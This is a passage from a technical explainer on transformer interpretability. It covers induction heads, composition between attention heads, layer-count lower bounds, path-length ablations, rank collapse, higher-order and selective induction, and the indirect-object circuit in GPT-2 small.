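Repetition can also increase the number of links. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each sequence contained two labeled images, then repeated one of them, and the model had to give the repeated image's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could only get the answer from earlier in the same sequence.

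The model reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and all eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. The strongest head alone could solve about 98 per cent of cases, and the other seven together could do about as well without it.

Three heads in the first layer attended to the previous token. Singh and colleagues tested pairs by switching off all but one head in each layer, while holding fixed the values that the second layer read. Guessing between the two labels gives 50 per cent accuracy. One previous-token head scored above that level when paired with any of three induction heads, another with either of two, and the third with just one. The best pair reached 90 per cent. The connections were many-to-many, and six of the 64 possible pairs worked.

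The other five first-layer heads helped through V-composition. When Singh and colleagues removed those five but kept the second layer's attention patterns unchanged, accuracy fell to 34 per cent. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85 per cent. The second layer's keys and values thus depended on different groups of heads, and V-composition mattered far more than in the language model of Elhage and colleagues. Singh and colleagues also computed composition scores for the same model, which showed the strongest links, but the rest were much harder to interpret than the results of removing heads.

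Retraining the model from scratch with only one active second-layer head tested whether it needed so many induction heads. It still learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head was active, but more slowly. One K-composition link was enough to provide the ability, and the additional pairs only made learning faster. This fits the distinction between new kinds of chain and more copies of existing ones.

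### Why a small single layer must fail

The experiments don't rule out that a one-layer model could do induction in some other way that training doesn't find. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that such a model would have to be very large. In their version of the task, the model must output, for every token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. This is the one-step case of a family of tasks that chain such look-ups together.

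Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision in each number. If one layer solves the task for sequences of length n, then

h · m · p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. The theorem needs an alphabet of only three symbols.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a position between 1 and k. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position. She doesn't know the position, so her message must let him recover any of her bits, which requires at least k bits.

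Now they build a sequence together. Alice's bits go in every second position. Bob places a question mark in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of each of the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, they get

0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The last question mark occurred once before and was followed by 0, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs 0 at the end, which is Bob's answer.

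For each head, the output at the last position is an average of values weighted by the exponentiated scores. Alice can compute her part alone, because each key and value depends only on one token and its position. She sends Bob the weighted average over her positions, which takes m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight, which takes one more. Bob combines these with his part to get the head's output. Over all heads, the message takes about C · h · m · p bits, for some constant C. It must contain at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so h · m · p is at least (n − 1) / (2C).

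When the alphabet has at most n symbols, two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as log n. Sanford and colleagues therefore describe the gap between one and two layers as exponential. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that, by similar arguments, a small single layer also cannot recognise correctly nested brackets.

The theorem allows any functions for computing the queries, keys and values from a token and its position, and any function for turning the final vector into an answer, so adding an MLP before or after the attention layer wouldn't help. But it assumes limited precision, and it requires a correct answer on every possible sequence, so it doesn't rule out a smaller model that is right most of the time.

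The bound is also weak at ordinary text lengths. For one layer of GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, h · m · p is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288, even with m set to the head size rather than the full width. In a sequence of 1,023 tokens, Alice has 511 bits to transmit, or about 8,000 if each of her symbols can be any of 50,000 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single layer of this size. Such a layer could in principle pack the whole text into the vector at the last position, and the final function could look up the answer there. But that function would have to be extremely complicated, and nothing suggests that training finds it.

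Trained one-layer models do fail at sizes where the bound doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues trained models on random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model with about 20 million parameters, excluding the token vectors, had difficulty learning the task, while a two-layer model learned it perfectly. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) used a linear readout to try to predict the next token from the residual stream after the first attention layer of deeper models. With standard attention, the readout was right 0.86 per cent of the time, compared with 0.78 per cent by chance.

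### Changing attention instead of adding a layer

One-layer models might fail for reasons other than the missing previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues tested whether its absence was the cause by giving each head a "smeared" key, a learned mixture of the key at a position and the key at the position before it. A single head could then find the token after an earlier "urs" without another layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. This is much stronger evidence for the cause than the correlation with depth.

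Xu and colleagues, from the Chinese company Baichuan, use a similar idea in KV shifting attention, which mixes both the keys and the values with those of the previous position:

new key at j = α₁ k_j + α₂ k_{j−1}

new value at j = β₁ v_j + β₂ v_{j−1}

Each head learns its own four coefficients. With α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, position 4 in the Dursley example has the key of "urs" and the value of "ley", which is what an induction head needs. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer with one head can represent their mathematical model of induction exactly, assuming infinite precision. The standard two-layer construction they compare it with only approximates this function and needs twice the width.

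The lower bound doesn't apply to this kind of attention. The key at each of Alice's positions depends on the symbol before it, which Bob chose, so she can no longer compute her part of the average alone.

In the experiment with random sequences, one layer of KV shifting attention learned induction perfectly and much faster than two standard layers, with half as many parameters. Four standard layers were no faster than two. However, KV shifting made no difference to how well models memorised fixed three-token sequences.

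So the two-layer threshold is a property of standard attention, in which every first-layer key and value comes from a single token. Induction still takes two steps with KV shifting, but the first step is built into the layer. This built-in step always fetches the immediate neighbour, whereas a first-layer head can also choose what to fetch by its content. Xu and colleagues therefore expect at most a constant saving on more general tasks, without changing how the required size grows.

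## How much short and long paths contribute to the output

Most paths through a transformer are long, but an induction head's prediction reaches the output along a path of length one. If most useful behaviour works this way, the long paths may add little to the model's predictions. Researchers have tested this in trained image networks and small transformers by separating the contributions of paths of different lengths.

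### Removing all paths above a chosen length

To test what an ordinary head contributes, one can set its output to zero. A virtual head has no output of its own to set to zero, since it exists only as a term in the expanded equations. Elhage and colleagues remove such terms by running the model several times on the same text and reusing recordings from earlier runs:

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
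2. Run it again with the recorded patterns. Record each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Every head now reads only the token vectors, and the logits come from the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Add each head's output from the previous run to the stream, and record its new output. The logits now include all paths through at most one head.
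4. Repeat step 3. Each further run lets in paths that are one head longer.

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, a first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 2, and a second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 5. The full output is 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18, where the 10 comes from the virtual head.

| Run | First head adds | Second head adds | Output | Second head's new recording |
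|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 18 | 15 |

In run 3, the second head reads 1 + 2 = 3, so its recorded output rises to 15, but that value isn't added to the stream until run 4. The change in loss from one run to the next measures what paths of a given length add when all shorter paths are already included. A model with L layers needs L + 2 runs, so the number of runs grows with the number of layers rather than the number of paths.

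Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads in their two-layer model together had only a small effect. This result doesn't depend on the composition scores they later corrected. They concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path and single heads, especially those in the second layer.

The test does not measure Q- and K-composition, because the recorded attention patterns already include their effects. In run 3, an induction head still attends to the right position, even though it no longer receives the output of the previous-token head that its pattern depends on. Induction therefore appears in the ablation as the effect of a single head. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) counts ten terms for two layers with one head each. Two are the direct path and the first head alone. The other eight are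 versions of the second head, since its query, key and value may each use the first head's output or not. Freezing the patterns merges these eight into two groups of four, one with V-composition and one without, and the ablation removes only the group with V-composition.

Virtual heads have a non-negligible effect in some small models. The image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues also relied on V-composition, especially from one first-layer head. Some of that V-composition may have been harmful, since performance improved in some cases when the influence of previous-token heads on the values was removed.

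Elhage and colleagues guessed that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The path counts give this some support. For every path through one head there are (L − 1) · H / 2 paths through two, which is 6 in a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer and 66 in GPT-2 small. Even if a typical pair in GPT-2 small were dozens of times weaker than a typical single head, the pairs could contribute as much in total, provided their contributions didn't cancel out. But these are only counts of paths, and training could make almost all of the pairs useless.

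### Short paths in deep image networks

The idea that deep networks rely on short paths is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. These image classifiers introduced the skip connections that transformers later adopted. Each module adds its output to its input, so a signal can pass through the module or around it. A network with n modules therefore has 2ⁿ paths.

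Veit and colleagues' main residual network had 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, and classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Removing almost any one module from the trained network made no noticeable difference, whereas removing any layer from a conventional 15-layer network without skip connections reduced accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues argue that removing a layer breaks the conventional network's only path, while removing a module leaves the residual network with half of its paths. The residual network's error rose smoothly as they removed or reordered more modules, as one would expect from an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged.

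Removing modules mostly destroys long paths. When 10 of the 54 modules are removed, about a third of the paths through 5 modules survive, but only 1.5 per cent of those through 17 and 0.04 per cent of those through 27. The network still worked after this removal, but its error rose from about 6 per cent to around 20 per cent.

To find out which paths mattered in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight. They ran images forward through the whole network, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen modules, bypassing the others, and measured how much reached the input. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the path's length.

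More than 95 per cent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. However, multiplying the number of paths of each length by the gradient along one of them showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

Veit and colleagues then retrained the network using only 23 randomly chosen modules for each batch of images, which centres the path lengths on 11.5. The error was 5.96 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.10 per cent for normal training. This is good evidence that training doesn't need the longest paths, but each batch still passed through 23 modules in a row, so the result doesn't show that a very shallow network would be enough.

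*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested shallower networks with several residual functions side by side in each block. With the same 1.7 million parameters, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42 per cent, about the same as two 110-layer networks (6.37 and 6.61 per cent). An 8-layer network did worse, at 7.37 per cent. On this task, parallel residual functions could therefore replace much of the depth, but not all of it. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) accepts the ensemble view but argues that the ensemble changes during training, which makes very deep networks easy to train while preserving the advantage of depth.

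Measuring gradients, like freezing attention patterns, misses some of the influence of earlier modules. The modules are non-linear, so how much gradient a module passes on depends on its input, which every earlier module helped to produce. A short gradient path can therefore depend on a long forward computation.

The path lengths in image networks don't carry over directly to transformers either. A path can go through or around each module in an image network, so the average path goes through half of the modules. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads in an attention layer or skip the layer, so the average path goes through 11.1 of the 12 layers. If one instead counts each attention layer as a single unit, as Veit and colleagues count modules, the average falls to 6.

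### Why attention alone makes all positions alike

Dong and colleagues found a reason to expect long attention paths to be useless. They proved that if a transformer has no skip connections or MLPs, and its weights are not too large, its output quickly approaches a rank-one matrix, which they call rank collapse. Every position then holds the same vector, so the output no longer distinguishes the tokens.

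Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of others, which makes the vectors more alike. If the weights were fixed, repeated averaging would make the vectors converge at a steady rate. In a transformer, the rate increases because the vectors also determine the weights.

The residual stream X can be written as 1xᵀ + R, where 1 is a column of ones, x is a vector that all positions share, and R is the remainder, with one row per position. Multiplying out the attention scores X W_QK Xᵀ then gives four terms. Two of them add the same amount to every score in a row, which the softmax ignores. A third is the same for every reading position, so only the fourth, R W_QK Rᵀ, can make two positions attend differently.

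Halving R therefore cuts the differences between attention patterns to about a quarter. Those patterns then average values whose differences have also halved, so the differences in the output shrink to about an eighth. Dong and colleagues turn this cubic effect into a bound for L layers with H heads each:

size of R after L layers ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · (size of R at the start)^(3^L)

Here c = 4βH / √d_qk, where d_qk is the dimension of the queries and keys and β limits the size of the weights. If c is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than one hundred-millionth after three.

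The exponent (3^L − 1)/2 also appears in the separation rank of Levine and colleagues. In their result, combining a query, a key and a value makes the output more complex, whereas here multiplying three small differences produces a much smaller one. Without skip connections, each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by H but also lengthens all of them, and the resulting collapse outweighs the growth in the number of paths.

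Skip connections add shorter paths. The path that skips every layer delivers the original token vectors unchanged, and paths through one or two heads lose much less of the difference between positions than paths through twelve. MLPs can also slow the collapse by magnifying small differences.

However, the theorem about skip connections is weak because it shows only that some settings of the weights avoid collapse. The simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so the attention layers do nothing. Dong and colleagues left a useful lower bound as an open problem. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites later work in which skip connections prevent collapse only if the weights are also large. It also cites a proof that layer normalisation can slow the collapse when a mask restricts attention, whereas Dong and colleagues had concluded that normalisation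 plays no role.

Experiments provide evidence for the basic effect. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, the representations at different positions rapidly became alike, both before and after training. The MLPs didn't prevent this. But they had been trained with skip connections, so removing these gave them very unusual inputs, and Dong and colleagues expect that retraining would slow the collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports that gradually changing the strength of the skip connections caused collapse during training in small language models with 12 and 24 layers.

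### Accuracy by path length

Dong and colleagues also measured how useful paths of each length are. They trained six-layer transformers with two or three heads per layer on three tasks: memorising random labels for 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and deciding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. After normal training, they picked random paths of a single length, added up their outputs, and used only this sum to make predictions.

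Paths of length one reached an accuracy above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the boundary task. Accuracy fell as paths got longer, to little better than guessing. The path of length zero was also useless because it carries no information between positions. Dong and colleagues concluded that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths and behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

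The experiment shows only that short paths are useful alone. A long path that corrects the errors of short ones would look useless alone, even if removing it made the model worse. Random sampling also favours short paths. Six layers of two heads have 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four, so a sample of ten paths of each length covers most of the length-one paths but only about 4 per cent of the length-four paths. If only a few long paths mattered, the sample would usually miss them.

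The path outputs also include attention patterns that depend on earlier layers, so this measurement, too, counts the effects of Q- and K-composition as part of short paths. The result agrees with the finding from Elhage and colleagues' ablation that moving information through many heads in succession contributes little in small models. Neither experiment shows that the attention patterns themselves take only a few steps to compute.

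Dong and colleagues suggested that models dominated by long paths are inefficient. Their most extreme example was GPT-3, whose average path passes through 95 of its 96 layers. As evidence, they cited work in which much smaller models performed similarly. That work doesn't separate the effect of path length from the many other differences between the models, so the suggestion is speculative.

### Measurements in larger language models

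No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these measurements of virtual heads or path lengths in a large language model, so the guess by Elhage and colleagues remains untested. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) may offer a suitable method. It approximates the separate contributions of chosen paths, even when the network has non-linear parts, but researchers have to check case by case how much the approximation leaves out.

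Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the small part of a model that best reproduces its full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, was enough to reconstruct the model's most likely predictions. This fits the results from small models, since paths confined to early layers can't be very long, but the study measured the subgraph's size, not the length of its paths.

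The closest recent measurement, in *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026), isolates what a group of whole layers computes only when all of them are present. For two layers, the method takes the result with both, subtracts the result with each alone, and adds back the untouched input. In the toy model above, this gives 18 − 3 − 6 + 1 = 10, the contribution of the virtual head. With frozen attention patterns and no MLPs, the method would always return the sum of the paths that use every layer in the group. In a real model, the result also includes the effects of Q-composition, K-composition and the MLPs.

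Kim and Lim applied this to groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. They divided the size of the joint effect by the size of what the last layer in the group writes. In Pythia-6.9B, training raised this ratio from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. In Amber-7B, the ratio for groups of six reached only 0.37. For every model and group size, subtracting the joint effect from the residual stream harmed predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length.

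So trained layers depend on combinations of earlier layers, and much more than untrained layers do. But the ratio can exceed 1 because it is not a share of the layer's output. Part of it may reflect the unusual inputs a layer receives when several earlier layers are missing. The method also combines all kinds of interaction, so a large joint effect among six layers could come from MLPs or changed attention patterns, with virtual heads contributing almost nothing.

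## Matching longer stretches of context

In the measurements so far, most paths through a small model added little to its predictions. But the number of paths sets a hard limit on what a simplified transformer can do on one task, which extends induction from matching one token to matching the last k tokens.

In the text A B C D B C E A B C, an ordinary induction head looks for earlier copies of the last token, C, and finds two, one followed by D and one by E. A head that matches the last three tokens finds only one earlier "A B C", which was followed by D. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) calls a head that matches the last k tokens a k-th-order induction head. Its attention score for a position is highest if and only if the k tokens before that position match the last k tokens of the text.

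Such a head is useful for predicting a k-th-order Markov process, in which each token depends on the previous k. Researchers usually draw new random transition probabilities for every sequence, so a model can't memorise them in training. It has to find earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and count which tokens followed. These counts, with a small correction for rare cases, give the best possible prediction.

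### Collecting the last k tokens

Before a head can compare two stretches of text, earlier layers must collect each stretch at a single position. In a two-layer transformer, k first-layer heads can do this in parallel. The first copies the token one position back, the second copies the one two positions back, and so on. A second-layer head then scores each position by how many of the k tokens match. This requires both Q-composition and K-composition, because the head's queries and keys both depend on the first layer's output.

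One head per layer is enough if there are more layers. In the construction of Rajaraman and colleagues, the first layer combines each position with the one before it, so every position holds two tokens. The second layer attends two positions back, which makes four tokens, the third attends four back, and the fourth attends eight back. Each position then holds 16 tokens. The 16 paths through these four heads each cover a different distance. For example, the token ten positions back arrives by the path through the second and fourth heads, because 2 + 8 = 10.

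For k = 10, each position needs its own token and the ten before it, so four layers collect the tokens and a fifth compares them. The paper's theorem gives the total as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, which is only four layers here. This appears to leave out the comparing layer, since the formula gives one layer for k = 1, where the paper's own construction uses two.

### Why the number of paths sets a limit

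Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the numbers of heads in the successive layers of an attention-only transformer. Layer L cannot contain a k-th-order induction head if

(H₁ + 1) · (H₂ + 1) · … · (H_{L−1} + 1) ≤ k − 2

The left-hand side is the number of paths through the layers below L, with the 1 again standing for a skipped layer.

For k = 10, the number of paths must exceed 8. With one head per layer, three earlier layers give only 2³ = 8 paths, so the model needs at least four earlier layers, or five in total. With three heads per layer, one earlier layer gives 4 paths and two give 16, so the model needs at least three layers in total. A two-layer model would need at least eight heads in its first layer.

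The proof assumes that attention in every layer before the last depends only on position, as it does in a previous-token head. Those layers can then combine only through V-composition, and each position receives fixed weighted sums of the tokens before it.

Suppose there are only two tokens, written as +1 and −1. Switching a token moves the residual stream along a single direction. Each path multiplies that direction by the OV matrices of its heads, so it adds at most one new direction. With P paths, each position therefore holds at most P independent numbers about the text, however wide the stream is.

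Now let q be the list of the last k tokens and c the list of k tokens before some candidate position. The part of the attention score that depends on q has the form

qᵀ M c + qᵀ m

where M is a k × k matrix of rank at most P, and m is a list of k numbers that depends on neither q nor c. Counting matches would make M the identity matrix, which has rank k.

If P is at most k − 2, the score depends on at most k − 1 independent weighted sums of the k tokens in q. Moving q in some direction therefore leaves the score unchanged for every c. The possible values of q are the corners of a k-dimensional cube, and q affects the score only through its projection along this direction.

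When the cube is projected to fewer dimensions, at least one of its corners doesn't remain a separate corner of the projection. For example, a three-dimensional cube seen along a main diagonal has a hexagonal outline, and two of its eight corners both land in the centre. A linear score can't have its only maximum at such a corner. So if c is the stretch that belongs to that corner, some other q scores at least as high as the exact match.

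The assumption about attention is plausible for simple cases. In a two-layer attention-only model trained on first-order sequences, the first layer attended almost entirely to the previous token, and its attention pattern hardly varied across 100 test sequences. In models trained on second- and third-order sequences, the patterns of some first-layer heads varied with the input. Rajaraman and colleagues suspect that training had not fully converged and expect the limit to hold approximately, but they leave the proof to future work.

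The limit also applies only to models that use a k-th-order induction head. A model might predict the next token well by another method. Earlier layers that attend by content could use Q- and K-composition, which the path count leaves out.

### How layer normalisation removes the limit

Adding layer normalisation removes the limit. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that three layers with one head each are then enough for any k.

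In their construction, a single head collects all k tokens at once by attending to them unequally. The latest token gets weight 1, the one before it 3, the next 9, and so on. Each token in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, which holds the sum of the weights at the positions where that token appears. Written in base 3, this sum shows which positions those are. The first layer does this for the last k tokens, including the current one, the second does it for the k tokens before the current one, and the third compares the two results.

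An ordinary dot product is a poor way to compare these vectors. Suppose k = 2 and the last two tokens are A B. A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, so the vector is (3, 1), where the first entry is the total for A. The table compares it with the vectors for all four possible stretches.

| Earlier stretch | Vector | Dot product with (3, 1) | Dot product after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
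| A A | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| B A | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| B B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

Without scaling, "A A" scores higher than the exact match, because the four vectors lie on a straight line and a linear score is always highest at one end of a line. Layer normalisation can scale each vector to length 1, which moves the points onto an arc. The dot product is then highest where the two vectors coincide. The rank argument no longer applies, because dividing each vector by a length that depends on the tokens makes the stream a nonlinear function of them.

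Unlike in the attention-only constructions, the stream doesn't need to be wider for larger k, but the number of bits of precision it needs grows in proportion to k. Suppose the last ten tokens are all A, and an earlier stretch differs only in its latest token. After scaling, the dot product falls short of 1 by less than a billionth. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round that difference away, so the construction is better evidence about what a transformer can represent than about how a trained model works.

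### Experiments with two and three layers

Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation on random sequences drawn from a vocabulary of two tokens. The models had one head per layer and a width of 16 to 64, and the sequences were 32 to 1,024 tokens long. They did three runs for each order, each lasting up to 25,000 steps.

Two-layer models came close to the best possible loss for orders up to 4, and three-layer models for orders up to 8, the highest tested. Under the limit for attention-only models, two layers could not form a fourth-order head and three could not form a sixth-order head. Earlier experiments by other researchers had suggested that models with one head per layer could not get beyond first order. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their models needed long training.

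These results show that training can find a good solution with few heads, but a low loss doesn't show which solution it found. Order 8 is also a demanding test of counting because there are 256 possible stretches of eight tokens, so even a sequence of 1,024 tokens contains each one only about four times on average.

A single layer is still too small in principle, even with MLPs and layer normalisation. For a model with H heads, width d and p bits of precision, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that accurate predictions from the last two tokens of a text of T tokens require

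2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

The proof resembles the one for basic induction, except that Alice and Bob exchange messages in both directions to find out whether their two sets overlap. This bound is also weak in practice, since one layer the size of GPT-2 small, at 16-bit precision, would satisfy it for texts of up to about 38,000 tokens.

### Two layers for any order

*What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that two layers are enough to match longer stretches of context. The three-layer construction collects two overlapping stretches, one in each of its first two layers, but neither step depends on the other. Two heads in the same layer can therefore collect both stretches, and a second layer can compare them.

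The paper then removes the extra head by giving its job to the MLP between the two attention layers. The remaining head collects the k tokens before the current one, with weights of 3, 9 and so on up to 3ᵏ. The other stretch contains almost the same tokens, so the MLP can compute it:

last k tokens = previous k tokens + current token − 3ᵏ · oldest token

The oldest token has more weight than all the others together, so the MLP can isolate it with a threshold and subtract it. For a vocabulary of S tokens, the construction needs a width of 6S + 3 (15 when S = 2), whatever the value of k. Two layers with one head each have only four paths, but with these non-linear parts the number of paths no longer limits how long a stretch the model can match.

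Trained models seem to learn a similar mechanism, at least for low orders. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of orders 1 to 3. In the third-order model, the first layer attended to the three previous tokens, with more weight on the more distant ones, as in the construction. This is more direct evidence about the mechanism than a low loss. Their proof that gradient descent succeeds covers only first-order sequences and a reduced model with most parts already set to suitable values.

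Exact matching may not be the best strategy. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) note that exact matches of long contexts are too rare to give reliable counts. They analyse the design with k heads in the first layer and one in the second, but without extremely large attention scores, so partial matches also count. If k = 3 and each matching token adds 2 to the score, an exact match has a weight of e⁶ ≈ 403, two matching tokens have a weight of 55, and one has a weight of 7.

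A marker at the start of the sequence can also absorb some attention, which has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count. Trained transformers did at least as well as classical counting methods in tests where shorter matches carried useful information or where adding a constant was the best method. Extreme precision therefore matters less in practice, because a model can predict well without perfectly separating exact matches from near ones.

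### Selecting the right rule from context

In k-th-order induction, extra attention layers help collect tokens, but more heads or an MLP can also do this. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) introduces a task in which the model must also work out which earlier token matters.

Each token in a sequence depends on just one earlier token, at a fixed distance called the lag. The lag might be 1, 2 or 3, and it varies between sequences. The input doesn't include the lag, so the model has to infer it from the text and then use the token at that distance to predict the next one. The probabilities that link the two tokens are the same in all sequences, so the model can store them in its weights.

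A k-th-order induction head could in principle solve this task by matching the last three tokens. But with the five-token alphabet used in the experiments, there are 125 possible stretches of three tokens, and each sequence has only 128 tokens. Identifying the lag takes much less data, because every position provides evidence about it.

The researchers construct a three-layer attention-only model that works as follows:

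1. At each position, the first layer attends to the tokens at the possible lags, in proportion to how likely each is to have produced the current token.
2. The second layer gathers this evidence from the whole sequence. With one head per possible lag, it can use all of the evidence without mixing up the lags.
3. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the most support and copies it. To predict token 11, for instance, it chooses between positions 10, 9 and 8.

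This circuit is called a selective induction head. Its first step makes comparisons, its second gathers evidence from them, and its last depends on that evidence. In the paper's simulations, the correct lag always got the most support, but this has been proved only for special cases, such as when there are two possible lags.

With lags of 1, 2 and 3, trained two-layer models failed in all four arrangements tested, which had either one or three heads in each layer. Three-layer models matched the construction's performance, so adding heads did not replace the third layer in these experiments. The first and third layers of these models had almost the same attention patterns as the construction, while the second layer gathered the evidence in a somewhat different way.

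However, no theorem shows that two layers must fail. D'Angelo and colleagues describe the models that failed as attention-only, and an MLP might perform one of the steps, as it does in the two-layer construction for k-th-order induction.

Using more than three layers brought no further gain. With five possible lags, adding heads to the second layer helped only until that layer had five. With five heads, the model predicted about as well as a method that uses the whole sequence to pick the most likely lag, so there was little left for more heads to improve.

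## A chain of heads in GPT-2 small

Most of the circuits so far come from two- or three-layer models that researchers trained for the purpose. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces a longer chain in GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary web text. The paper studies how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

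Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

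### The chain, layer by layer

Researchers number the layers and heads of GPT-2 from 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The table lists the 16 heads that form the main chain, with the positions they use in the example sentence.

| Group | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Depends on earlier heads through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | – |
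| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | – |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | K-composition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | V-composition, some K-composition |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Q-composition |

At "went", the previous-token heads write that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the queries of the induction heads match this information in the key of "went", so the heads attend there. This is the same K-composition as in ordinary induction, where the head would then make "went" more likely as the next word. Here, later heads instead use its output as a signal that "John" has occurred before and where it occurred.

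The duplicate-token heads provide the same information in one step. They match the second "John" directly with the first and write the position of the first into the residual stream at the second.

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy what the induction and duplicate-token heads wrote there. This is V-composition, so a pair such as 3.0 and 7.9 forms a virtual head. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear attention patterns and mainly affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the signal from the other heads.

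The name movers work at the same position, "to", and read the output of the S-inhibition heads through their queries. This Q-composition reduces their attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Their average attention to the right name is 0.59.

The longest chains therefore have four heads, such as 4.11, 5.5, 7.9 and 9.9, linked by K-, V- and Q-composition in that order. If every head in one group fed every head in the next, there would be 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 such chains, out of about 10 million paths through four heads in GPT-2 small. The shorter route through the duplicate-token heads would add 36 chains of three heads.

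Only the last head in the chain moves "Mary", so, ignoring MLPs, the answer's path has length one, as it does in induction. In a test with frozen attention patterns, only the name movers would appear responsible for the result, even though three earlier heads helped determine where the name movers attended.

### A pointer rather than a name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the position where "John" first occurred. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. Some of these sentences swapped the positions of the two names in the first clause, and others replaced the names with random ones.

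With the right position but a random name, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With both reversed it was −3.16. A simple sum describes the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Most of the effect thus comes from the position signal. This signal seems to give the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position, because signals taken from sentences with a longer opening worked equally well.

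### Path patching

Removing a head from a model affects every later component, so it can't establish which link matters. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes what one head sends to one chosen receiver. To test whether head 8.6 affects the queries of head 9.9, for example, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the output of every head in both runs.
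2. Run the original sentence again. Give head 8.6 its output from the three-name version and fix all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs respond to the change.
3. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only that query replaced, and let everything after it respond normally.

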